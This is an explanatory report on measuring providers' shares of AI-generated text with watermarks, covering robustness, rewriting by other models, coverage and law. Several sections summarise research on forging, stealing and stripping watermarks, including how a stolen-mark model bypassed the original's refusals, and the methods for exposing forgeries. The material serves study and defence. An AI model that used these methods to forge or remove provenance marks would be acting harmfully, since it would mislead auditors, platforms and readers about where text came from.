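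*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* presents a watermark that is guaranteed to survive a limited number of edits. It uses one fixed green list for every position, so a token's colour does not depend on its neighbours, and changing a token can affect only that token's score.

The earlier passage has 80 green tokens out of 200, and the threshold of *z* = 4 requires 75, so it can lose five green tokens and still pass. With a fixed list, it is therefore guaranteed to survive any five substitutions, even if an editor who knew the key chose them. With a window of one token, each substitution can turn two green tokens red, so the guarantee covers only two substitutions, and with a window of four it covers only one. Ordinary editors do much less damage than this worst case, because many of the tokens they affect were already red or stay green by chance.

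Five words out of 200 is a small allowance, and the fixed list is a particular problem for counting. Because "the" always has the same colour, the proportion of green tokens in human writing depends on which common words are on the green list. If several of them are, all human text will score somewhat high, and longer texts will score higher still. An accurate baseline for each key is therefore even more important. A fixed pattern is also easier for outsiders to learn, and therefore to forge.

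### When a second model rewrites the text

A count can go wrong even when nobody is trying to evade the watermark. Many people draft with one chatbot and polish with another, or have a model translate what they wrote themselves. The text then carries the mark of the last model that was free to vary the wording.

| What happened to the text | Mark that a detector would probably find |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it, and Claude corrected the commas | None |
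| A person wrote it in Polish, and Claude translated it | Claude's |
| ChatGPT wrote it, and Claude rewrote it throughout | Claude's |
| Claude wrote it, and an unmarked model translated it | None |
| A person wrote it and quoted a long answer by Claude | Claude's, in the quotation |

The last case is one that Anthropic itself has warned about, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

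When one provider's marked model rewrites text from another's, the text moves from the original provider's count to the rewriter's. Suppose two providers' models each drafted 10,000 articles, and the first provider's customers had the second provider's model completely rewrite 3,000 of theirs. If both detectors find 90% of the marks, the first provider gets 6,300 hits and the second 11,700. The total is the same as without the rewriting, but the second provider appears to have written 65% of the articles instead of half.

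Better detection can't correct this, because both detectors are working properly. The errors would cancel out if equal numbers of articles passed in each direction between providers. But a provider with a popular editing or translation tool would process text from all the others, and from people who had never used a chatbot to write. If providers were charged for each detection, that provider would also pay for text drafted elsewhere.

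If a second model rewrites only some of a document's paragraphs, the document may carry both models' marks. If both detectors flag it, an analyst who counts documents will count it twice. Counting tokens instead would help if the detectors could find where each mark starts and stops.

Proofreading adds little of the mark, even though the model also writes out the entire text again, because the instruction to correct only grammar and punctuation makes nearly every next word certain to be the one the person wrote. If a 600-token article contains 20 places where the model had a completely free choice, the green-list scheme with a quarter of the vocabulary green and δ = 2 adds about nine green tokens. The number of green tokens varies by about eleven through chance alone. Even 20 free choices is a high estimate for proofreading, because a missing comma can usually go in only one place. As Anthropic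 explains, more editing gives the mark more words to attach to, so somewhere between "fix the commas" and "make this sound more professional" the article starts to be detected as Claude's.

### What should count as synthetic?

Counting text by who chose the words can give odd results. If a person writes a hotel review in Polish and has Claude translate it, the review carries Claude's mark even though it describes a real stay. If Claude invents a review and a person then replaces every word, the mark is gone but the stay is still made up. Anthropic says it is arguable whether the second review is still AI-generated. It is also arguable whether the first one should count as AI-generated. According to Mondo, OpenAI also says that its mark can't show how much a person contributed.

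The EU AI Act's duty to mark output doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input, as Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the European Commission's guidelines also exempt AI-generated translations, source code and short outputs such as captions.

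Anthropic marks translations anyway, because it applies the mark in the model, whatever the user asks for. Another provider could leave its translations unmarked and still comply with the law. If both translated the same number of hotel reviews, only Anthropic's would be counted. A charge based on the count would then penalise Anthropic for marking more than the law requires.

Exempting translations from a count wouldn't suit every purpose either. The mark is the same whether a guest has a model translate one review or a publisher has it translate one page into forty languages. The guest adds one review to the site, as they would have without a chatbot, but the publisher adds forty pages to the web. If the worry is crowding, those pages belong in the count even if a person wrote the original.

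The provider can often tell whether its model wrote a text or only translated or edited it, because it sees the request as well as the answer. It could report what fraction of its long outputs are translations or edits of user-supplied text, and an analyst could use that fraction to split the count. The split would be approximate, since people don't publish everything they generate and may publish translations more often than other answers. A site could also ask its reviewers whether they used a model to write their review or only to translate it, but those who invented a stay would have a reason to say they only translated it.

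## Can text be made to count against a provider that did not write it?

When Claude rewrites a ChatGPT draft, the text moves to Claude's count, but Claude did at least write the final words. A count can also include text that the provider's models never wrote. Someone can learn a mark from a provider's output and imitate it, or edit genuine marked text to change what it says. Even without bad intent, a model trained on marked text may reproduce the mark in its own writing.

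Research on forged watermarks, or spoofing, mostly concerns single texts, such as fake news that appears to come from a trusted chatbot. Such a text does harm only if people notice it, and then somebody will probably investigate. A text forged only to raise a provider's count doesn't need to be noticed, so it can be a dull product description that nobody reads closely.

If a charge or ranking is based on the count, rivals have a reason to publish such pages, and the provider can always claim that some of its hits are forged, even if none are. Ye's lower limit on a provider's share holds however heavily people have edited the text, but it doesn't answer that objection. It relies on a false positive rate from human writing, and good forgeries pass the watermark test far more often than human writing does.

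### How many forged pages would double a count?

Suppose an auditor tests a sample of ten million pages, and one provider's models wrote 100,000 of them, or 1%. If forged pages are as easy to detect as genuine ones, about 102,000 of them would double the provider's recorded share. (The number is slightly above 100,000 because the forged pages also enlarge the sample.)

A forger needs fewer pages if people edit genuine text before they post it. If the mark is still detectable in only 40% of the provider's pages, an auditor who knows this multiplies the number of detected pages by 2.5. But a forger can post pages unedited, and if the mark is detected in 80% of them, each forged page adds an average of two pages to the corrected count. About 50,000 forged pages then double the provider's estimated share.

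If the ten million pages are a random sample of a billion, the forger has to publish about 100 pages for every one that ends up in the sample. On a site with 10,000 reviews, however, about 100 forged reviews would double a 1% share. Narrow collections like this remove much of the bias from length and genre, but they also take the fewest forgeries to distort.

### Imitating a mark

A green-list mark makes certain words more common after certain other words. Someone who collects enough of a provider's output can compare it with unmarked text, see which words appear suspiciously often, and have another model favour them. This gives them a partial guide to the mark but not the key. *MarkSec* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks on watermarks, treats learning the mark this way as the usual first step in forgery.

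*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) automated the whole process. The researchers collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and then used a different open model to write text with a forged watermark. A forgery counted as successful only if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 found the watermark and GPT-4 rated the text as good writing. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens.

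All five schemes tested were green lists. The table gives the range of success rates across two marked models and two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | Tokens that determine the green list | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None, as the list is fixed | 79–85% |
| KGW-Hard, which forbids red tokens | The previous token | 89–97% |
| KGW-Soft, which only favours green ones | The previous token | 82–96% |
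| KGW2-SelfHash | The candidate token and usually one of the three before it | 81–87% |
| KGW2-Sum | All three preceding tokens | 54–77% |

KGW2-Sum was the hardest to forge because a forger has to learn so many combinations of three tokens. But a wider window also makes the mark easier to damage by editing. Using several keys may not help much, since Jovanović and colleagues also forged a mark whose provider used more than one.

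An attacker could also add the mark to existing text. When a paraphrasing model that favoured the learned words rewrote unmarked text, at least 74% of the results passed as watermarked. A rival could use this to make human-written pages count as another provider's text.

A rival that only wants to raise a provider's count could more simply order the pages from the provider's own model. At the same price per answer, 102,000 pages would cost about $140, and every mark would be genuine. But the provider would earn that money, and it might notice the order and refuse it. An imitator needs the provider only at the start and can then mark any amount of text, including text that the provider's model would refuse to write. In the experiment, one of the marked models refused every harmful request, while the model that forged its mark refused only 4%.

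### Are distortion-free marks safer?

None of those five schemes is distortion-free, but even a distortion-free mark favours particular words under any one key. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely after a particular run of words, and the key favours "overcast". Someone who sees that run in a thousand answers will see "overcast" follow it in well over half of them. An imitator can learn this preference just as it can learn a green list.

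An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, tried to forge SynthID-Text's watermark. They trained a small model on a larger model's marked answers, measured how the training changed its word choices, and applied the same changes to a model that had not been trained on those answers. On creative writing prompts, 84–89% of the forgeries passed a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, compared with 97–98% of genuine marked text.

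On book reports, only 6–13% of the forgeries passed, about the same as the 7–9% for unmarked text from the same models. (If the false positive rate were really 1%, the unmarked figure would have been far lower, so all these rates are somewhat inflated.) Because the method worked well on one kind of writing and failed on another, it is hard to predict how well it would work on product reviews or news articles.

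The SynthID-Text experiments also used small models (at most 8 billion parameters) from a single family. When An and colleagues imitated models from two other families using a green-list mark, 43–55% of the forgeries passed at the same nominal threshold.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have also forged Gumbel-max marks. Comparing word frequencies doesn't work for those marks, so the imitator has to train a model on marked text. In the paper's own experiments with green lists, training took 640,000 marked texts, while the frequency method took 30,000 longer ones. The trained model still couldn't reliably forge a list with a window of three tokens.

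These results show that distortion-free marks can be learned, but they come from open models in a laboratory, so the $42 is not an estimate of the cost of imitating Claude or ChatGPT. A forger who could query the detector could forge text more easily. In the green-list experiments, picking the best of five attempts brought success close to 100%, which is one argument for keeping detectors private.

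### Changing what a marked text says

Someone who wants to embarrass a provider doesn't need to learn its mark. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of advice about a medicine, including "do not take with alcohol", and somebody deletes "not". In the earlier green-list example, with 80 green tokens out of 200 and now a window of three, the deletion lowers the expected score only from 4.9 to about 4.8. The text still passes easily, but its most important instruction is reversed.

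Gloaguen and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing because it exploits the mark's resistance to editing. Making a mark more likely to survive honest corrections also makes it more likely to survive dishonest changes.

Altering a single text doesn't change a simple count of pages, since the model wrote nearly all of it and the page was already in the provider's count. The alteration matters more under a tax on misinformation, where deleting one word could move a page from the untaxed group to the taxed one. A forger could also publish a thousand slightly different versions of one genuine answer. If the count includes copies because they take up space, all of them would count towards the provider.

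*DualGuard* (2025) proposes a defence that uses two watermark patterns, one for harmless content and one for malicious content. If someone turns a harmless marked text into a malicious one, the detector looks for the second pattern and finds too little of it. The defence depends on the software recognising the new content as malicious, so it would probably miss a changed price or opening time, and perhaps the missing "not".

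### Models that inherit a mark

Companies often train a small model, the student, on answers from a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher's answers carry a watermark, the student learns some of the same word preferences. Sander and four others called such watermarks "radioactive" in 2024 and saw the effect as a way to catch companies that copy a model without permission. For a count, it is a source of error, because the student's text can be attributed to the teacher's provider.

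Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested three watermarks: Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and Meta's TextSeal. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model solved mathematics problems, and for each watermark they trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on roughly 2,000 to 2,400 of the teacher's solutions. The student's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, whether or not the training text was watermarked.

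All three watermarks passed to the student models. For TextSeal, the probability of a match at least that strong occurring by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. When every student received the same number of solutions, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

That tiny probability is weak evidence that a detector would flag a page by the student. Sander and colleagues fed the training solutions back to the student and scored the word it predicted as most likely at each position, rather than text it wrote freely. They also pooled between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions. If the evidence were spread evenly, a 200-token text would score about a quarter of a standard deviation above unmarked text, and its chance of passing a threshold that 1% of unmarked texts pass would be about 2%.

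Free-form writing can carry much more of the watermark. An and colleagues also tested student models trained on SynthID-marked answers without the extra forging step. On creative writing prompts, 38–43% of their texts passed the nominal 1% threshold, compared with 6–15% before training. On book reports, the rate rose from 7–9% to 11–18%. If people published 100,000 creative pieces by such a student, about 40,000 could count toward the teacher's provider, which neither wrote nor sold them.

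These student models trained almost entirely on one teacher's watermarked answers. A model trained on billions of web pages, only a few of them watermarked with any one key, would presumably inherit a much weaker watermark.

The student's operator can also remove most of the trace. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports a median p-value (the probability of so strong a match by chance) of about 10⁻⁶³ for students trained directly on SynthID-marked text. Paraphrasing the training text first raised it to about 0.00011, and paraphrasing aimed at the mark raised it to 0.18, which is no evidence of a mark. How much of a student's output counts towards the teacher therefore depends on how another company prepared its training data.

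### Telling forged marks from genuine ones

An imitator reproduces a watermark best in word sequences that were common in the text it learned from. Forged green-list text should therefore have a larger surplus of green tokens in common sequences than in rare ones, where the imitator had few examples to learn from. The provider's software has the key, so it can mark rare sequences too. Gloaguen and colleagues used this difference to build a test for forged text.

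Even genuine text shows some link between colour and frequency, because common sequences often leave the model little choice. To allow for this, the main version of the test has the provider's model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and checks whether both texts show the same link.

The table gives the share of forgeries that the tests detected while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine texts. The ranges cover two imitation methods and green lists with windows of one to three tokens.

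| Length of text | Forgeries exposed |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

At 200 tokens, with a different set of prompts, the tests exposed only 3–25%. A single review is therefore too short to judge. An auditor can join several texts from one source, so six pages of 500 tokens from the same website would give a fairly reliable answer. A forger could respond by spreading the pages across many accounts.

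A weak test can still help to correct a count, by the same formula that corrects for false alarms. Suppose a provider has 200,000 hits, half of them forged, and all the pages have 500 tokens. If the test exposes 16% of forgeries and wrongly accuses 1% of genuine texts, it flags 17,000 pages, or 8.5%. The estimated forged share is

(8.5% − 1%) / (16% − 1%) = 50%

But the auditor has to know which method the forger used. An auditor who assumed the test exposes 62% of forgeries would estimate the forged share at only 12%.

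The test should also catch many inherited marks, since one of the two imitation methods is to train a model on marked text. It wouldn't catch the altered medicine advice, because the marks in that text are genuine. Gloaguen and colleagues found that human editing of genuine text doesn't lead to more accusations of forgery, which protects honest editors but also piggyback forgers.

Forgeries become harder to expose only slowly as the forger's training data grows. With nine times as much data, the share of 1,000-token forgeries exposed fell from 94% to 87%, at a stricter limit on wrongful accusations. But the test isn't guaranteed to work against new forgery methods, and Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that an imitator that adapts as it learns might avoid leaving these traces. They left out the fixed green list because other researchers had shown that it can be forged perfectly.

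The test also needs the key and the provider's model, so the provider is the natural party to run it, but it gains from every page it can reject as forged. If the test were allowed to wrongly flag 1% of genuine pages as forged, the provider could strike out about 1,000 of 100,000 genuine pages, and at 5% it could strike out about 5,000. If a charge depended on the result, someone other than the provider would have to set that limit in advance.

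### Marks based on digital signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide such a signature in the words themselves:

1. The model writes an opening stretch of tokens as usual.
2. The software hashes that stretch and signs the result with the private key, which gives a string of bits. It adds spare bits for error correction and scrambles the string so that it looks random.
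3. The model writes the next few tokens. If their hash doesn't match the first bit of the string, the software discards them and the model tries again.
4. It continues in this way, with one short block of tokens for each bit, until the text contains the whole string.

The detector hashes the blocks to recover the bits, then checks the signature against the opening. Collecting millions of marked texts doesn't help a forger, because a new opening needs a new signature. Fairoze and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any text that passes almost certainly contains a long run of tokens from a genuine marked text. Text from a student model that had learned only the teacher's word preferences would also fail the test.

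A forger can still copy a genuine signed passage onto thousands of pages, or put false statements around it. The signature shows that the provider's model wrote that passage, so an auditor who counts only the signed tokens would not blame the provider for the rest.

Editing can break the guarantee, which holds only if an unbroken stretch long enough to contain the opening and the whole signature survives. If the signature takes 300 bits and each bit takes four tokens, the signature alone fills 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words, which rules out reviews and comments. If people change one token in a hundred at random, the chance that all 1,200 survive is about 6 in a million.

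Error correction can repair a few wrong bits, but it also has to cover places where only one word fits and that word may not carry the bit the software needs. Deleting a word is worse than replacing one because it shifts all the later blocks.

A statistical mark degrades much more gradually, as OpenAI's synonym tests showed. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that schemes built to resist forgery give up other useful properties, which has kept them out of practical use. A count based on signatures would be very hard to inflate with newly forged text, but it would consist mostly of long answers that people had pasted unchanged.

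## Which providers mark their text, and who can read the marks?

Some large providers mark only a little of their text, which makes their share look too small. For now, this is probably a bigger problem than forged pages, which make a provider's share look too large. Coverage, the fraction of a provider's output that carries a mark, depends on which products, countries and settings the provider includes, and it can change quickly. For example, in August 2026, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI's watermarking as focused on images and audio. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced a watermark for text.

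### What each provider does

The table gives the position in December 2026, except where a cell has an earlier date.

| Provider | Scheme | Products and regions | Default setting and exceptions | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, since 2024; unclear for the API | On in Gemini | Approved users (November 2025) |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text with its own key | Claude products, the API and three cloud partners, worldwide | On; six older models are unreliable at non-default sampling settings | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
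| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; selected models in the API worldwide | On for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; off in the API unless the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Meta, Microsoft, Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | All three have signed the EU's Code of Practice | Unclear |
| xAI | No mark in the wording (August 2026) | None | Planned to use hashing, metadata and private detection tools instead | Unclear |
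| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear | Neither has signed the Code; Chinese labelling rules apply to their services in China | Unclear |

Anthropic's coverage is the widest of these. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that the mark would apply to Claude models released from 2 August onwards, on the web, on partner clouds, in the programming tool Claude Code and in the API (which other companies' software uses to access a model). Anthropic then added older models, and by early December it listed 19 models that watermark their text, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024.

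Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p setting. Top_k limits each draw to the *k* most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. A shop that changes one of these settings and generates thousands of product descriptions with one of these models might publish them with little or no mark. Pooling the texts can make up for a faint mark, but it doesn't help if the mark is absent.

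Extending a mark to older models also creates a false trend. Suppose a provider's models write 10% of the new reviews on a site every month, and the portion of those reviews that carry the mark rises from 20% in August to 95% in December. If the detector finds every marked review, the provider's recorded share climbs from 2% to 9.5%, although its true share stays at 10%. Pages from before August 2026 contain no Claude mark, so a count of the whole web would mostly miss Claude's earlier output.

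OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and describes a phased approach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, the mark is on by default only for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in the European Union. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that API customers anywhere can opt in with selected models.

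Cybernews reported in October that the mark would reach eligible EU users on all plans over the following weeks. On 6 November, the Japanese consultancy Timewell (2026) still couldn't confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

The API exception may affect measurements of crowding more than the regional limit does. Someone who publishes ten thousand pages a month probably generates them through the API, because copying them from a chat window would take too long. Chatbot users may never publish the answers they get. Under its default settings, OpenAI could therefore mark many private conversations but leave most mass-produced pages unmarked, even in Europe.

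Google has marked text in Gemini for longer than the other two providers have marked theirs, but it is unclear whether text from its API also carries the mark. If it doesn't, a count would also miss pages mass-produced through Google's API. Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Text that Claude writes for those customers counts towards Anthropic, because the mark comes from the model, not the seller. That suits a count of what each company's models wrote, but a tax on whoever sold the text would also need sales records.

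Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but signing it doesn't show which texts they mark. Meta's engineers have published several papers on their own watermark, TextSeal, but the papers aren't evidence that Meta's products use it.

In August, xAI took the opposite position from Anthropic. The website Noqta reported that the company refused to put a statistical mark in its text and promised that outputs would stay "clean and fully user-owned". It planned to comply with the law through hashing, metadata and private detection tools. With hashing, a provider could store a short fingerprint of every answer and check whether a given text matches one. But moving a comma completely changes an ordinary hash, so it would find only exact copies. xAI announced this plan before the EU's deadline for existing systems and may have changed it since.

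### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to Cybernews, a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

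The Act requires marks, but not ones that make a fair count possible. Desmarais points out that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work. Two providers might therefore both comply even if one's detector finds twice as many marked texts as the other's. The Act also requires only that people can tell the text is artificial, so a mark doesn't have to identify the provider. If every provider used the same mark with no provider code, that might serve the law's purpose better than the current marks do, but nobody could use it to work out each provider's share.

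The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out ways to comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the article. Signatories gain legal certainty, because they may rely on the Code to show that they comply.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission counted 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for organisations that use AI systems (some signed both). These numbers are a poor guide to how much text carries a mark. The provider section's signatories include OpenAI and Google, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, and companies that only supply marking tools can sign it too. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

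Southern reports that the Code doesn't require marks on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The exemption makes sense for judging single texts, since detectors miss many marks at that length, but it is a serious gap for counting, because most product reviews and nearly all comments are that short. Anthropic's mark applies to all text from supported models, so the pooled scores of a million short posts could show Claude's share of them. This method couldn't count short posts from a provider that used the exemption, because they would have no marks.

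The duty falls on whoever provides the AI system, which may be a different company from the one that made the model. A Spanish firm that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's API probably has to make sure the assistant's output is marked. Anthropic tells customers who put Claude into their own products to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires. OpenAI's opt-in gives European customers a way to comply, and some will presumably switch it on, but an American publisher with no customers in Europe has little reason to.

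Limiting the mark by region may also be hard to defend, because text generated in one region can be used in another. The Act covers providers outside the Union when people use the output inside it. A marketing agency in Texas could have ChatGPT write Polish product pages for shoppers in Poland, and the pages would carry no mark by default. It is debatable whether a provider complies if it marks text based on the user's location. Anthropic said it marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. It is still evaluating other approaches, so its worldwide coverage may not last.

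### China's labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text stating that AI produced the content. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a mandatory national standard specifies for each type of content where the label must appear, what it must include, and parameters such as its size or how long it stays on screen.

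A provider code in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies only the text, and people rarely publish machine-written text as a file. If someone pastes three paragraphs from a chatbot into a review form, the form receives only the words. The visible label survives only if the person copies it too. Where the metadata survives, the code would be better for counting than a statistical mark in almost every respect. It would work as well for a 20-word comment as for a novel, and it would cause few false alarms unless someone forged it.

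The Measures encourage providers to add digital watermarks as implicit labels but don't require them to. A provider can therefore comply without putting a statistical pattern in its text. It can also leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

The Measures require Chinese platforms to check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell readers when they find one. European law gives nobody quite the same role. If an upload has no such label, the platform must add a notice when the user declares that AI made the content, and mark it as suspected AI content when other traces suggest that AI made it. A platform could total these notices by provider for files whose metadata is intact. For pasted text, it would usually know only that the content was synthetic or suspected to be.

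### Open-weight models

The schemes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use all add the mark in the sampling software, which a provider controls when it runs its own model. Anyone who downloads the parameters of an open-weight model controls the sampling software themselves and can leave the mark out.

Google has published code for SynthID-Text that works with Hugging Face's software, which many people use to run open models, so a small company can mark its text without inventing a scheme. OpenAI also plans to release its technology as open source, according to Engadget. But each company chooses its own key. Even if a hundred companies used SynthID-Text, an auditor couldn't read any of their marks unless the companies shared their keys or offered detectors.

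The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a company that offers a chatbot based on an open model has to mark the chatbot's output. Lupa.cz argues that hundreds of freely available models contain no mark and that nobody can require them to have one. This overstates the law but is largely right in practice, because enforcement depends on finding somebody who provides a service. For example, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in November 2026 about running Qwen 3.8 27B, one of Alibaba's models, on his laptop. No company was supplying that output, and nobody but Willison could have switched on a mark.

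*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) puts the mark in the model's parameters instead. Before releasing the model, the developer draws a small random number for every token in the vocabulary and permanently adds it to that token's raw score. Tokens with high numbers then appear slightly more often, whichever software someone uses to run the model. The developer keeps the numbers secret and tests a text by checking whether tokens with high numbers appear in it more often than expected.

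The scheme resembles a fixed green list, but it favors tokens to varying degrees. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows, nobody can remove the mark without making the model's text worse. They also added random noise to the parameters of two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. By the time the detection rate fell to 50%, the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

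This only partly solves the problem. Somebody with an unmarked copy of the same model could compare the two and subtract the difference to remove the mark, so the developer must never release both. The method also can't mark text from open models that people have already downloaded. A count based on it would have the same unreliable baseline as one based on any fixed list. Everyone who runs the model produces the same mark, so the count would show how much text came from a developer's model but not which company or person ran it.

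If text from open models lacks such a mark, watermark detectors can't distinguish it from human writing. The providers' shares would then add up to less than the total amount of synthetic text, and nobody could tell from the marks how much was missing. If a charge on marked text led publishers to switch to open models, the recorded amount would fall while the real amount stayed the same.

### When one provider marks 95% and another 15%

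Suppose a collection contains 10,000 documents from each of two providers' models. The first provider marks nearly all of its text. The second marks only text generated in one region, and doesn't mark text from its API. Each provider's detector finds 80% of that provider's marked documents and has no false positives.

| | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
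| Coverage | 95% | 15% |
| Documents detected | 7,600 | 1,200 |
| Corrected estimate if the auditor's coverage figure is 5 points too low | 10,600 | 15,000 |
| Corrected estimate if it is 5 points too high | 9,500 | 7,500 |

Without a correction, the first provider appears to have written over six times as much as the second. Dividing each number by the detection rate and the coverage would give the true figure of 10,000, but only if the auditor knows the coverage precisely. An error of five percentage points in the coverage would barely change the estimate for the first provider, but could put the estimate for the second anywhere from 7,500 to 15,000.

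Low coverage also magnifies false alarms. If the auditor assumes a false positive rate of 1% but the real rate is 1.2%, a collection of a million documents leaves about 2,000 unexpected false alarms in each provider's count. After the correction for detection and coverage, these add about 2,600 documents to the first provider's estimate and about 17,000 to the second's, which is more than the second provider's models wrote.

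A provider's average coverage may also be wrong for a particular collection. Suppose the second provider wrote 1,000 reviews on an Italian site, where 60% of its text carries a mark, and another 1,000 on an American site, where 1% does. The detector finds about 480 on the Italian site and 8 on the American one. An auditor who assumes 15% coverage everywhere would estimate 4,000 reviews on the first site and fewer than 70 on the second. The auditor needs a separate coverage figure for each site, which even the provider may not know because it can't easily see where its customers publish.

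Limiting a mark to Europe can also lower its detection rate, because much of the text that Europeans generate isn't in English. textGrain, for example, is harder to detect in other European languages. If the second provider's detection rate is 50% instead of 80%, the detector finds 750 of its documents, and the first provider appears ten times as large as the second.

These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real coverage may be higher or lower than 15%. Even so, a count of marks across English-language websites in December 2026 would probably greatly overstate how much text Anthropic's models produce relative to OpenAI's.

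### Who can run the detectors?

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools for checking whether content came from their models, but neither tool tests text for a watermark. OpenAI's public tool, introduced in May in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), checks images for marks and metadata, and since July it has checked audio as well. Anthropic's free tool checks for the metadata that Claude attaches to files.

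OpenAI restricts access to its text detector partly because the detector has limitations. According to Cybernews, the company wants approved researchers and expert organisations to help "evaluate reliability and responsible uses". Southern reports that OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Google's text detector was also open only to approved users in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight companies' practices.

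Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies can also use it to check marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

A regulator or an academic team could therefore apply for all three detectors and make a limited count. Anthropic does not include review sites or social networks among the groups it names, although these platforms have complete lists of their own posts. Researchers with a detector would have to crawl the site for posts or persuade the platform to share them. A platform that wants to measure AI text on its own site would have to persuade several providers to let it use their detectors.

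Counting also requires many more tests than checking a single suspicious article. Checking a million documents for three providers' watermarks takes three million tests. If each provider keeps its key secret, the auditor has to send every document to all three or have them run the tests on a shared copy. That may be unacceptable for private messages or unpublished manuscripts.

An auditor who wants to pool short posts also needs the detector's score for each one, because a result of only "mark found" or "no mark found" discards most of the information in the score. An auditor who only counts flagged documents still needs to know the false positive rate at the detector's threshold. Ideally, auditors could also change the threshold. The provider can offer all of this without revealing its key.

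Providers have good reasons for some secrecy. A public detector would help forgers, and students and employees have reason to fear a tool that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred. Both risks are much smaller with an auditor who publishes only totals, so providers could reasonably give auditors more access than they give the public.

### What a provider loses by marking

OpenAI had evidence in 2023 that watermarking could drive away customers. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, and 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, according to the blog post *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). Another survey that OpenAI commissioned the same month found that people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one, The Wall Street Journal reported. People seem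 to support detecting AI text in general, but many don't want their own text marked.

Noqta reports that OpenAI shelved its earlier watermark plans because of such resistance. The survey can't show how many users would have left, because it asked about a hypothetical product and people often keep using services they say they will give up. But a company could hesitate even if it expected to lose fewer than 30% of its users. If 30% of customers cut their spending by a tenth, revenue would fall by 3%, the same percentage as the Act's maximum fine for a large company.

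Willison concluded in 2024 that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since anyone who wanted to cheat could use another company's model. He assumed that rivals were free not to mark their text, and the question in OpenAI's survey was based on the same assumption. A law that requires every provider to mark its text removes much of the disadvantage, because users who switch chatbots still get marked text. This may explain why OpenAI accepted a default mark in the EU but not elsewhere, where its customers can still move to a provider that promises unmarked text.

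Anthropic took on that disadvantage everywhere at once. In its announcement, it reassured customers that the mark uses no extra tokens, doesn't harm quality and can't identify anyone. It isn't publicly known how many customers, if any, Anthropic has lost over the mark.

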